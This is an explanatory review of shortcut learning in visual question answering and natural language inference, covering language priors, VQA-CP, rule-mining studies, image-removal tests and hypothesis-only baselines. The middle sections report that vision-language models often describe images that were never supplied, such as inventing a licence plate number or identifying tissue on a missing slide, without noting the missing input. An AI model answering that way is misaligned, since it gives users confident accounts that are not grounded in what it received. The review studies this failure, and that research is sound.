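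Goyal and colleagues also compared HieCoAtt's answers to the two photographs in each pair. After training on the original data, it gave both photographs the same answer in 59.9% of pairs and answered both correctly in 13.5%. After training on the balanced data, those figures were 49.4% and 17.7%. Even after training on the original data, HieCoAtt was using the picture, because its answers differed in the other 40.1% of pairs, but it did not use the picture well enough to get most pairs right.

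### Changing the answers between training and test

VQA v2 weakened the correlations, but its training and test questions still had the same statistics, so a network could gain from learning the correlations. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) made the statistics differ between training and test. They built one version of the new dataset, VQA-CP ("changing priors"), from each edition of VQA.

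They pooled the training and validation questions and grouped them by their opening words and their answer. For example, "What color is the" questions answered "white" formed one group, and those answered "black" another. Each group then went entirely into the training set or the test set. In the training sets of both versions, "tennis" is the most common answer to "what sport" questions. In the test sets, it is "skiing" in the first version and "baseball" in the second.

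The procedure also tried to include in the training set the words and answers needed for the test. In the first version, the 1,000 most common training answers covered about 95% of the test answers. A network could therefore learn what skiing looks like from other kinds of question, even if "skiing" was not an answer to "What sport" questions in training. The general mix of photographs stayed the same.

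Every network that Agrawal and colleagues tested did much worse on VQA-CP. MCB's accuracy fell from 59.71% on VQA v2 to 36.33% on the version of VQA-CP made from it. On yes/no questions, its accuracy fell from 77.91% to 41.01%, which is below chance. Harder pictures could reduce accuracy to chance, but they don't easily explain a score below it. The network must have been using the training correlation, which now pointed to the wrong answer.

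On "other" questions, MCB fell less, from 51.76% to 40.57%. Agrawal and colleagues list "what sport is" among the question types in the first version on which every network lost more than 10 points. Compared with the 41% figure, this loss is more direct evidence that trained networks use a correlation between questions about sport and their answers. But MCB still got about 40% of the "other" questions right, while a program that always gave the most common training answer for each question type scored 2.39%, so MCB can't have been relying only on the opening words.

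VQA-CP is also a harsher test than its purpose requires. Except where the ten people disagreed, "skiing" is never the answer to a "what sport" question in its training data, so a network may learn that "skiing" isn't a possible answer to such questions. Even a network that uses the picture fully could learn this from VQA-CP, but nothing in the original VQA data would teach it this. The size of the fall in accuracy on VQA-CP therefore doesn't measure how much a network trained on the original VQA relies on "tennis".

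Agrawal and colleagues also designed a network, GVQA, that separates recognising what is in the picture from predicting what kind of answer the question needs. The part that processes the picture doesn't receive the question's opening words, so it can't learn to associate "what sport" with tennis. Another part predicts the kind of answer, such as a colour, and the network then picks a colour from what it has recognised. For yes/no questions, the network checks whether the thing mentioned in the question is in the picture.

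GVQA scored 39.23% on the first version of VQA-CP, against 26.88% for SAN, the network it was built from. The improvement came almost entirely from yes/no questions, where GVQA scored 64.72% against SAN's 35.34%. On "other" questions it scored 24.86% against 24.70%, so the design did little for questions like those about sport. On the original VQA, where relying on the language prior still helps, GVQA scored 4.74 points lower than SAN.

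### Methods that exploited the reversal

VQA-CP became the standard test for methods meant to reduce reliance on the language prior, and reported scores rose steadily. Teney and colleagues argued that much of this progress was not real. Within each question type, answers that are common in VQA-CP's training set are rare in its test set, and vice versa. A method can therefore score well by giving answers that were rare in training, without becoming better at using pictures.

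To demonstrate this, they wrote a program that picks answers at random, with rarer answers more likely. Each answer's probability is proportional to one divided by the number of times it appears for that question type in training. For example, if a question type had 900 "no" answers and 100 "yes" answers in training, "yes" would get a weight of 1/100 and "no" a weight of 1/900, so the program would answer "yes" 90% of the time. The program doesn't use the picture, and it uses the question only to identify its type.

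Teney and colleagues compared this program with a standard network and with two simple changes to that network. One change discards the network's highest-scoring answer and uses the second-highest. The other adds training examples that pair a question with a random picture, and penalises the network for giving the answer that was correct for the original picture. They also set aside 8,000 of the training questions to measure performance on questions with the same statistics as the training data.

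| Method | Yes/no | Number | Other | All VQA-CP test questions | Questions set aside from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 42.98% | 12.18% | 43.95% | 38.82% | 64.73% |
| Random guesses, rare answers preferred | 83.25% | 49.30% | 0.02% | 31.81% | 24.35% |
| Network with its first choice struck out | 82.44% | 27.63% | 22.26% | 40.61% | 30.90% |
| Network with random pictures added | 83.89% | 41.60% | 44.20% | 55.37% | 54.24% |

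The random guesser scored higher on yes/no and number questions than every published method in the comparison. Removing the network's first choice nearly doubled its yes/no score on the VQA-CP test, but more than halved its overall score on the questions set aside from training. Adding random pictures raised the overall test score by more than 16 points, almost all of it from yes/no and number questions. The gain on "other" questions was 0.25 points.

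Researchers had missed this partly because of how they ran their tests. VQA-CP has no validation set, so many of them chose their settings using the test set, which favoured settings that happened to reverse the answers. They then checked for side effects by retraining the method on VQA v2, where the answers are more balanced, so there was less to reverse and the harm hardly showed. Teney and colleagues recommend testing the same trained network on both kinds of question, as in the last column of the table.

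Teney and colleagues also recommend focusing on "other" questions, which have too many possible answers for random guessing to work. With a smaller penalty on the random pictures, the network gained 2.04 points on "other" test questions and lost 2.26 points on those set aside from the training data. They take such a trade-off as a sign that the network generalised better, but the improvement is much smaller than the gains on yes/no questions had suggested.

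This criticism applies to the methods for fixing the problem, not to the earlier finding that ordinary networks fall below chance on VQA-CP's yes/no questions. Those networks could not exploit the reversal.

### "What sport" and a racket in the picture

The correlations described so far are between a question's wording and its answer. A network can also use a simple rule that combines a few words of the question with something in the picture. Such a rule predicts "tennis" far better than the wording alone, which is right 41% of the time.

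Manjunatha, Saini and Davis (2019), in *Explicit Bias Discovery in Visual Question Answering Models*, searched for such rules in a trained network's answers. For each of more than 200,000 validation questions in VQA v2, they recorded the words of the question, the network's answer and the part of the picture to which the network gave most attention. They matched that part to one of 1,250 groups of similar image patches, such as giraffes, pizza or people eating. A standard algorithm then listed combinations that often occurred together. For each rule, it calculated

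confidence = (cases that match the rule's conditions and have its answer) / (cases that match the conditions)

One rule was that if a question contains "what", "sport" and "playing", and the patch shows a tennis player, the answer is "tennis". Other rules depended only on the question. A question with "why" and "blurry" tended to get the answer "movement", so the network might give the same answer for a picture that wasn't blurred.

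These rules describe what the network tends to answer, but not how it arrives at the answer. A network that recognised tennis perfectly would also answer "tennis" when the patch showed a tennis player, so finding the rule doesn't show a fault. The method also depends on how well the patches are grouped. One group mixed scissors with toothbrushes, and the method could hardly detect rules about colour.

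Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, used an object detector to label the things in each picture. They then searched the VQA v2 training set for rules, which were combinations of words and objects that predicted an answer, and looked for cases where those rules fail. The search produced about 1.12 million overlapping rules, roughly 90% of which combined words with objects.

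One rule was to answer "tennis" when the question contained the words "what" and "sport" and the picture contained a racket. Of the questions it matched, the rule was correct for 98.05% of the 667 in the training set and 98.97% of the 291 in the validation set. One of the three validation exceptions was "What sport field is in the background?", asked about a picture with a racket in it and a soccer field in the background. The trained networks UpDown and ViLBERT both answered "tennis" to this question.

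A racket is part of what makes a game tennis, so in most pictures it is close to being a core feature. It is a much better reason to answer "tennis" than the words "What sport is". The rule fails when the racket isn't part of what the question asks about, as in the soccer example, or when people use a racket for another sport such as badminton. Using the racket is a fault only if the network doesn't also use the court, the ball and the rest of the question, and only these exceptions can reveal that.

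Dancette and colleagues collected the 63,298 validation questions for which every matching rule gives the wrong answer into a set called VQA-CounterExamples. UpDown scored 63.52% on the whole validation set and 33.91% on the counterexamples. ViLBERT, which was pretrained on a separate collection of captioned images, scored 67.77% and 39.24%. A program that only followed the rules would score zero on the counterexamples, so both networks were doing more than that. The counterexamples also have less common answers and may be harder for any network, so it is hard to say how much of the drop comes from relying on the rules.

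To find rules the networks might be using, Dancette and colleagues looked for ones that matched the networks' answers even when those answers were wrong. On 31 validation questions that contained "what", "sport" and "this" and had a skateboard in the picture, UpDown and ViLBERT always answered "skateboarding", which was wrong for four. A question-only network mostly answered "baseball", so the picture had influenced the other two. The four errors are consistent with the networks using the skateboard as a shortcut. But the search covered more than a million rules, so some would match the networks' answers perfectly by chance, especially rules that apply to only a few questions.

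Results on the counterexamples also support the criticism of VQA-CP. Dancette and colleagues trained UpDown on the ordinary VQA v2 data with each of seven methods for reducing bias. The method that adds random pictures had raised the VQA-CP score from 39.74% to 55.37%, but it raised the score on the counterexamples by only 0.50 points. That was the largest gain of the seven methods, and three lowered the score.

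### Familiar answers and altered pictures

The share of "tennis" answers in VQA affects recent vision-language models less, but they can still give a familiar answer when the picture shows something else. *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with slightly altered pictures of well-known things, such as a chicken with three legs or an Adidas logo with four stripes. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?", so the wording didn't suggest a wrong answer.

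Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini all answered every question about 66 unaltered pictures correctly. On the main test, which covered seven kinds of picture, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and they gave the familiar answer 75.70% of the time. For animals with an extra leg, accuracy was 2.12%.

The overall average includes optical illusions, which are yes-or-no questions. The models scored 50.87% on these, about what guessing would give. The average for the other six kinds of picture is 11.4%. One of the six, a grid in which one cell broke the pattern of the others, had no well-known answer to remember. The models got 22.44% of the grid questions right, and in 43.45% of cases they gave the number that would have fitted the pattern. The expected answer can therefore come from the rest of the picture as well as from training.

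Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the models' image-processing parts, and it counted the legs with 95.26% accuracy. The information was therefore available at that stage, much as in the earlier experiment with covered objects, which makes it less likely that the models give the familiar answer because they can't see the extra leg. Asking the models to check their answers or to rely only on the picture helped very little.

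Removing the background had a larger effect. Average accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, while the share of familiar answers fell from 75.70% to 35.12%. The surroundings, such as the car behind a car logo, seem to push the models towards the familiar answer. But accuracy rose by only about half as much as the familiar answers fell, so the models replaced many of those answers with other wrong ones. The models were also poor at counting. Models trained specifically to count reached 36.02% on the original test. People with limited time scored between about 45% and 96%, so some of the pictures were difficult for them too.

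On part of the test, accuracy rose to about 40% as models wrote more reasoning before answering, then declined as they wrote still more. Vo and colleagues attribute the decline to overthinking, but the same pattern would appear if the models reasoned longest about the hardest pictures.

These failures resemble the "tennis" case because the model relies on what is usually true and gives too little weight to the picture. But "chickens have two legs" is a fact about the world, while the 41% figure for "tennis" depends on which photographs and questions are in the dataset. Knowing that chickens have two legs helps a model with nearly every real photograph, including those that are blurred or hide a leg. It becomes a fault when the picture clearly shows three legs and the model still answers "two".

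Newer models still make these mistakes, to varying degrees. Vo and colleagues report that GPT-5 and Grok-4 did similarly poorly. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026), a later study, repeated parts of their test. On the altered game boards, GPT-4.1 scored 0.0% and GPT-5.2 scored 35.7%. On the altered logos, they scored 12.1% and 33.1%. GPT-5.2 did clearly better, but it still got about two thirds of the questions wrong.

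*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) used a different set of altered pictures. GPT-5 answered 93.2% of the counting questions correctly for the original pictures but only 15.1% for the altered ones. It gave the familiar answer for 84.5% of the altered pictures, which accounts for nearly all its errors. Claude Sonnet 4 did about as badly, answering 19.5% correctly. The effect depended heavily on the subject. On questions about industry, GPT-5 scored 85.1% for altered pictures, higher than its 72.6% for the originals. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026.

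## Answering questions about an image that has been removed

Researchers can also test how much a model relies on an image by asking the question without it. Malinowski, Rohrbach and Fritz (2015), in *Ask Your Neurons*, did this with DAQUAR, a collection of 12,468 questions and answers about photographs of indoor scenes. Their best network answered 19.43% of the test questions correctly. A version trained on the questions alone answered 17.15%, so the photographs added only 2.28 percentage points.

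They also asked people to answer without seeing the photographs. The people's score was 7.86% according to the paper's text but 7.34% according to its results table, which lists 7.86% as the score of an earlier system. The question-only network scored more than 9 points higher than either figure. It had learned which answers were common in DAQUAR from thousands of the dataset's questions, whereas the people had to rely on common sense.

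People who could see the photographs scored 50.20%, so the photographs contained plenty of useful information that the network was poor at extracting. On a reduced test of 297 questions about 25 photographs, the best scores were 34.68% with photographs and 32.32% without, a difference of seven questions.

### What the test can measure

A model that receives only part of the input, like this question-only network, is called a partial-input baseline. It shows how well that part predicts the answers in a dataset. Goyal and colleagues' question-only network for VQA is another example. Researchers also use such baselines for pairs of sentences, hiding one sentence from the model.

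In tests of recent models, researchers usually take a model already trained on images and text together and remove the image only during testing. This shows what the model can do without an image, but not what it does when it has one.

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right with images and 60 right without them. The images must have corrected at least 20 answers. They may have contributed to many more, because the model might read the answer from the image whenever there is one and rely on the question's wording only when there isn't. The test therefore gives only a minimum for how much the model uses images.

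### Leading models without images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six widely used benchmarks. MMMU-Pro and Video-MMMU cover academic subjects, and Video-MME covers videos of many kinds. VQA-RAD covers radiology, MicroVQA covers microscopy, and MedXpertQA-MM covers medicine in general.

The models answered each question with the images or video and then without. The prompt stayed the same, so it could still tell a model to base its answer on the image, and nothing in it mentioned that the image was missing. For each model and benchmark, the researchers calculated

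mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks near the top of that range.

Asadi and colleagues call a response a mirage if it describes a nonexistent image without any sign of doubt. To count mirages, they wrote 200 open-ended questions about pictures and sent them to models with no picture attached. GPT-5 judged the responses, and any that neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty counted as a mirage. All the models they tested produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When asked for the number on a licence plate, Gemini 3 Pro answered "BYR 3342" and added that the plate was from Texas. GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle when asked to identify the tissue on a slide.

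Adding an instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised most models' rates to between 90% and 100%. Mirages were less common in the companies' ordinary chat products than in the programming interfaces that researchers use.

Inventing an image and answering correctly without one are separate behaviours. At least one of the two tissue descriptions must be wrong, and a model could get a multiple-choice question right while pointing out that the image is missing. The mirage rate measures how often models fail to notice or admit that the image is missing, while the mirage score is more informative about the benchmarks.

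### A text-only model that beat radiologists

Asadi and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA with the images removed. ReXVQA is a set of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. On the private part of its test set, the text-only model outscored every leading model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

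Like the 2015 network, the text-only model is a partial-input baseline. Its score shows that many of ReXVQA's answers can be inferred from the wording of the questions and answer options. It doesn't show that the other models use the same clues, because the researchers didn't train those models on these questions. Comparing its score with the radiologists' is also unfair, because they had not studied 100,000 questions from the same source. The question-only network trained on DAQUAR had the same kind of advantage over people who were guessing.

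### Subtracting chance

The mirage score doesn't separate lucky guesses from answers worked out from the text. If every question has four options, random guessing gives 25% accuracy on average. A model that scores 60% without images and 80% with them has a mirage score of 60/80, or 75%. Subtracting 25% from both scores gives 35/55, or 64%.

*Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) uses this correction under the name "chance-corrected blind retention":

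retention = (accuracy without images − c) / (accuracy with images − c)

Here c is the score expected from guessing, which is 1/k for a question with k options and zero for a question the model answers in its own words. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) applies the correction to a model with 3 billion parameters on two benchmarks, BLINK and the multiple-choice part of MathVerse. The correction lowers the value for BLINK from 0.83 to 0.27 and the value for MathVerse from 0.85 to 0.66. Without the pictures, the model kept most of its above-chance performance on MathVerse but little of it on BLINK.

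Yes/no questions need the largest correction for guessing. If a model guesses at random without images, scoring 50%, and scores 75% with them, its mirage score is 67%, even though it got no information from the text. The version of VQA-RAD that Asadi and colleagues used consists entirely of yes/no questions.

They also report that in every case the accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding images. For yes/no questions this is a weak finding, because a coin toss scores 50% and images can add at most 50 points to that.

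Asadi and colleagues report how many questions each of three models got right on three benchmarks without images. The table uses those counts, with c set to 25% for MMMU-Pro and 20% for the other two benchmarks, whose questions have options A to E.

| Model | Benchmark | With images | Without images | Mirage score | After subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | MMMU-Pro | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
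| GPT-5.1 | MedXpertQA-MM | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| GPT-5.1 | MicroVQA | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MMMU-Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MedXpertQA-MM | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MicroVQA | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | MMMU-Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | MedXpertQA-MM | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
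| Gemini 3 Pro | MicroVQA | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |

The correction lowers the average of the nine cases from 63% to 47%, which is still high for questions written to test image understanding. The three models differ more than the headline range suggests. Without the images, Gemini 3 Pro keeps only a quarter to a third of its above-chance accuracy. After the correction, images added more to its score on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM than it achieved without them, so the claim does not hold in every case.

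The value of c is approximate. If the right answer is "C" more often than "A", a model that always chooses "C" scores above 1/k without understanding the question. And a model that declines to answer some questions can score below chance.

### Questions that no model answered without the image

The counts come from a benchmark-cleaning procedure that deletes every question at least one of the three models got right without images. It left between 23% and 26% of the questions. Asadi and colleagues attribute the large losses to leaked test questions and hidden statistical patterns, among other causes, but lucky guesses also explain much of the loss. If three models guess independently, all three miss a question 42% of the time with four options (0.75³) and 51% of the time with five. Guessing alone would delete roughly half of each benchmark.

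The remaining questions are a better test of whether the models use images. GPT-5.1 got 67.1% of the remaining MMMU-Pro questions right once it had the images. Guessing again would have got about a quarter of them right, so the images made a large difference.

On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with images, and the two Gemini models scored 22.1% and 23.2%. Guessing would give 20%, so the images seem to have helped very little. The models may have stuck to the answer that the text suggested, which was wrong for these questions. But this kind of filter also keeps questions that are very hard or have a wrong answer in the key, and the models would do badly on those even if they used the images fully.

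### Where the right answers come from

Models can score above chance without the image in at least three ways. They can use patterns in the benchmark, general knowledge, or test questions memorized from their training data.

*Watch Before You Answer* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of questions about videos that can be answered without the video, from patterns or from general knowledge. One question asks how a cookie changes after someone decorates it, and one of the options is "It becomes more colorful". Another asks where a person is pouring cooking oil, and of the four options (the wok, the sink, the floor and the counter), only the wok is plausible. A third asks what a person relies on for support while descending a cliff, and anyone who knows about climbing can answer "a rope".

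Patterns in a benchmark are most like the "yes" and "tennis" cases, because they depend on how people or programs wrote the questions. Knowing about ropes is more like knowing that chickens have two legs, and the flaw is in the question, which doesn't need the video. A model that remembers a test question may have neither the knowledge nor a general rule, in which case it will fail on a new question of the same kind.

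Qwen2.5-3B's original training data is unlikely to have contained the ReXVQA test questions, because the model came out about nine months before ReXVQA. The remaining explanations for its result are patterns, which it could have learned from the 100,000 training questions, and medical knowledge, which it could have learned from those questions or already had.

The evidence is less clear for the leading models. Asadi and colleagues found that adding the benchmark's name to the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. The name might help the model recall the test questions, or it might only indicate what kind of question to expect. The prompts for the main comparison also contained these names, which probably raised the scores without images.

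### Telling the model to guess

Asadi and colleagues also asked GPT-5.1 the same questions after telling it that the image had been removed and that it should give its best guess and a reason. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. Of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, it scored higher without these instructions in 23, higher with them in 5, and the same in 2.

They conclude that the model uses hidden patterns when it responds as if an image were present, but not when it treats its answer as a guess. The result is consistent with that, but the experiment covers one model and one wording of the warning. The warning also asked for a written reason and contradicted the rest of the prompt, which still referred to the provided image. Either change might have lowered accuracy. A better test would use several wordings, including one that doesn't ask for a reason.

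To find flawed questions that can be answered from the text alone, people who build benchmarks often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. If the model scores higher when it isn't told this, whatever the reason, the check will miss some of those questions.

### Videos, diagrams and college exams

*Watch Before You Answer* uses videos from benchmarks whose makers had tried to prevent this problem. Video-MME's designers, for example, removed questions that a leading model of the time could answer without the video. Later models, given only the questions and answer options, scored as follows.

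| Benchmark | Chance | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-MME | 25.0% | 48.2% | 51.3% | 53.3% | 58.2% |
| Video-MMMU | 9.8% | 41.0% | 52.7% | 52.7% | 61.1% |
| MMVU | 19.8% | 57.1% | 61.0% | 60.6% | 63.4% |

All of these scores are far above chance. They rose on every benchmark from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, so part of a newer model's higher total can come from knowing or inferring more, rather than from understanding videos better. Newer models don't always score higher without images, though. Gemini 3 Pro scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro without them on all three benchmarks in the earlier table.

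The researchers used the same test to clean a collection of training questions about images and videos, removing the 31% that GPT-5-mini got right from the text alone. A model with 7 billion parameters scored up to 6.2 points higher on the video benchmarks when trained on the remaining questions than when trained on all of them. As with VQA's balanced pairs, the training data affected how well the model learned to use the images and videos.

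*MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on the text of 23,250 questions from 18 image benchmarks, without the images, and collected eight answers per question from each model. Most of the models were smaller and cheaper ones, such as GPT-5-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Average accuracy was 66.7% on AI2D, which uses science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, the college-level benchmark that MMMU-Pro refines. Both consist mostly of multiple-choice questions, so some of the correct answers are due to chance.

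Yuan and colleagues then removed the 40.7% of questions with an average accuracy above 50%, or above 80% for yes/no questions. Because the average covers 40 answers, a single lucky guess can't remove a question. This makes 40.7% a more reliable estimate of how many questions can be answered from the text alone than the three quarters that Asadi and colleagues' procedure removed, although the two studies used different benchmarks and models.

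### Removing a word instead of the picture

A test that keeps the image can show more about what a model does when it has one. In *SurgCheck*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with questions about images from gallbladder operations. A typical question is what action "the bipolar" is performing. Surgeons use this instrument for particular tasks, so its name suggests the answer. The researchers wrote a second version of each question, replacing the name with a neutral term such as "the tool" and identifying the tool by a red box, an arrow, its position or the hand holding it.

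They trained LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B on the original questions and tested it in three ways.

| Type of question | Original question with image | Original question without image | Name removed, with image |
|---|---|---|---|
| What action is the tool performing? | 79.4 | 72.6 | 29.7 |
| What is the tool acting on? | 52.6 | 47.8 | 36.9 |

Removing the image lowered the model's score by 5 to 7 points, while removing the instrument's name lowered it by 16 to 50. The drop from removing the name is much stronger evidence of a shortcut, because the model still had the image and did badly. Part of that drop may come from unfamiliar wording, since the model had trained only on questions that named the instrument. Shin and colleagues would have to train a model on both kinds of question to find out how much.

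The model did use images for harder questions. On questions about an anatomical structure in relation to another, it scored 20.3 with the image but no names, and 11.1 with names but no image.

### A benchmark that models fail without images

In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) got a very different result with 540 images from 21 public benchmarks. Six open models answered 40% to 69% of the original questions correctly with the images, but only 5% to 9% without them. Qwen3.5-9B, the best of the six, fell from 69.3% to 8.7%.

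Singla and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new versions of the question for each image, some based on the original question and one based only on the image. Without the images, the six models scored between 1% and 10% on these, so the result doesn't depend on one way of phrasing the questions.

Some of the images came from AI2D, where Yuan and colleagues' models had scored 66.7% from text alone. The format probably explains much of the difference. Models had to produce their own answers, which another model compared with the correct ones, so they couldn't eliminate unlikely options from a list. Many of the images were also charts or contained text, and a number in a chart is hard to guess without seeing it.

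The models also differed. The six open models had roughly 4 to 11 billion parameters, and Singla and colleagues didn't run this test on the larger commercial models, which have learned more facts. The test also counts a response as wrong if it points out that the image is missing, so caution could lower a model's score. *Same Reward, Different Skills* shows how much the choice of questions affects accuracy even without answer options. Without images, Gemma-3 kept about three quarters of its accuracy on ordinary questions from a training collection, but scored exactly zero on a task designed to require the image.

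### Models released since mid-2026

*Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) repeated the image-removal test on 28 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model answered 1,116 science questions with and without images. Together they got 11,102 of 31,248 answers right (35.5%) with images and 6,570 (21.0%) without them. The mirage score is therefore 59% before any correction for chance. The total combines strong and weak models, so it can't show whether the newest ones depend less on text.

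Only 9.2% of the responses given without an image explicitly mentioned that necessary visual evidence was missing. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, similarly found mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0% for 14 models. Their remedy is a separate program that checks whether the question and image match before releasing the model's answer.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) attributes mirages to ordinary training, which doesn't cover how to respond when the image is blank or unrelated, so the model answers as though the expected image were there. The researchers trained ten models to decline in such cases, and mirage rates fell from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%. The models stopped inventing answers for blank images, but sometimes still invented them when given a real image of the right kind that wasn't the one in question. They also declined some questions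 that came with a valid image.

This training makes a model better at noticing that the image is missing, but doesn't necessarily make it use the image more when it is there. *Mirage Probes* (2026) looks in a model's internal activations for signs that an answer given with an image didn't depend on the image. To choose which answers to examine, it still has to compare them with the model's answers without the image, because the output alone doesn't show whether an answer depended on the image.

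## Predicting "contradiction" from the word "cat"

In natural language inference (NLI), a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether, given the premise, the hypothesis must be true (entailment), must be false (contradiction) or could be either (neutral). The label depends on how the two sentences relate, so a model that sees only the hypothesis should do little better than guessing. But on the best-known NLI dataset, such models get about twice as many answers right as guessing would, helped by words such as "cat" in the hypothesis.

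### How "cat" became a sign of contradiction

The dataset is the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman and colleagues released in 2015. Its premises are captions of photographs from the photo-sharing website Flickr. Paid online workers read each caption and wrote three sentences about it: one that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely not true. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) reports 549,367 pairs for training, 9,842 for validation and 9,824 for testing, excluding pairs without an agreed label.

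A worker can write a false sentence without much thought. Most captions describe people doing something, so the worker can write that they are asleep, or that nobody is there. If the caption mentions a dog, the worker can write about a cat instead. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) suggest that "cat" is common in contradictions probably because so many of the photographs show dogs.

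Such patterns are called annotation artifacts because they come from the way the workers carried out their instructions. Some may come from the example in those instructions. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the example gave "There are animals outdoors" as the true sentence, and "animal" and "outdoors" became two of the words most typical of entailments. The example's neutral sentence was about puppies running "to catch a stick", and workers often wrote neutral sentences by adding a purpose in the same way.

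Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, points out that datasets like SNLI treat a caption as a complete description of everything important in the scene. Anything important that the caption leaves out counts as absent, so naming a different animal is enough for a contradiction, even though a photograph captioned as showing a dog could also include a cat.

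The word "cat" can be relevant to the label. If the premise is about a dog, "cat" is part of what makes the hypothesis false. But "A cat is on the sofa" is true if the premise describes a cat on a sofa. A model is using a shortcut if it answers "contradiction" because of the word "cat" without checking the premise.

### Classifiers that see only the hypothesis

Gururangan and colleagues tested how well the artifacts predict the label by training fastText, a simple text classifier, on the hypotheses alone. It uses single words and pairs of neighbouring words, and otherwise ignores word order. It classified 67.0% of SNLI's test examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset made in a similar way but with premises from fiction, letters, telephone calls and other sources, it scored 53.9%, compared with 35.4% for the same baseline.

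*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) reports the same kind of test, run at about the same time with a neural network on ten datasets. On six of them, the network did better than always guessing the most common label. The table shows five of the ten datasets.

| Dataset | Where the hypotheses came from | Always the commonest label | Hypothesis only |
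|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote one for each label | 34.28% | 69.00% |
| SPR | A program filled in templates | 65.44% | 86.57% |
| FN+ | A program replaced words in the premise | 57.48% | 61.11% |
| SICK | Rules altered existing sentences | 56.87% | 56.87% |
| MPE | Simplified captions of the same or another picture | 42.40% | 42.40% |

The gain was largest on SNLI, as one would expect if the workers' habits were the cause. But the label could often be predicted from the SPR hypotheses too, although nobody wrote them to fit a label. Many of them are about whether someone or something was sentient, and the network could correctly classify experts as sentient and a campaign as not sentient using general knowledge about the world. In FN+, the clue seems to have been bad grammar, because wrong replacement words often made the sentence ungrammatical. A high score without the premise can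 therefore have several causes, as with the questions that models answered without images.

Newer classifiers have produced similar results. Román Jaimes trained ELECTRA-Small, a small pretrained language model, and got 61.6% accuracy from the hypothesis alone and 89.4% with the premise. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, got 72% from the hypothesis alone with BERT, a larger pretrained model, using about a quarter of the training pairs. Because the score depends on the classifier, it is only a minimum estimate of how much information about the label the hypotheses contain.

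### How much "cat" reveals

Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

PMI is zero if the word and the label are unrelated, and positive if they occur together more often than chance would predict.

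Poliak and colleagues report that "cat" occurs 49 times and that 84% of these hypotheses are contradictions, which comes to 41. They don't state which part of SNLI they counted. It can't be the training set, where "a cat" alone occurs 1,718 times by Román Jaimes's count, so it is probably the validation or test set, with just under 10,000 pairs each. For the PMI this hardly matters, because the total number N cancels out. With a third of all pairs labelled "contradiction",

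PMI(cat, contradiction) = log [ (41/N) / ( (49/N) × (1/3) ) ] = log 2.51 ≈ 0.92

using natural logarithms. A hypothesis with "cat" in it is about two and a half times as likely to be a contradiction as an average hypothesis, a difference too large to be chance even with 49 sentences.

Without a correction, words that appear once or twice and happen to have the same label each time would have the highest PMI. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count of a word with a label. A word that appears once, in a contradiction, then has counts of 101, 100 and 100 for the three labels, and its PMI falls from 1.10 to less than 0.01. The correction has little effect on words common in the training set. "A cat" occurs 1,718 times, 85% of them in contradictions, and its PMI falls only from about 0.94 to 0.84.

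The 84% is a rough figure, since each of the 49 sentences changes it by about two percentage points. Proebsting and Poliak listed the most frequent words that appeared in contradictions at least 80% of the time in their portion of SNLI's training set. "Cats" is on the list, with 89% of its 199 occurrences in contradictions. "Cat" must be more frequent but isn't on the list, so its share there was probably below 80%. Some phrases are better clues than the word alone. In the whole training set, 90% of the 726 hypotheses with "cat is" were contradictions.

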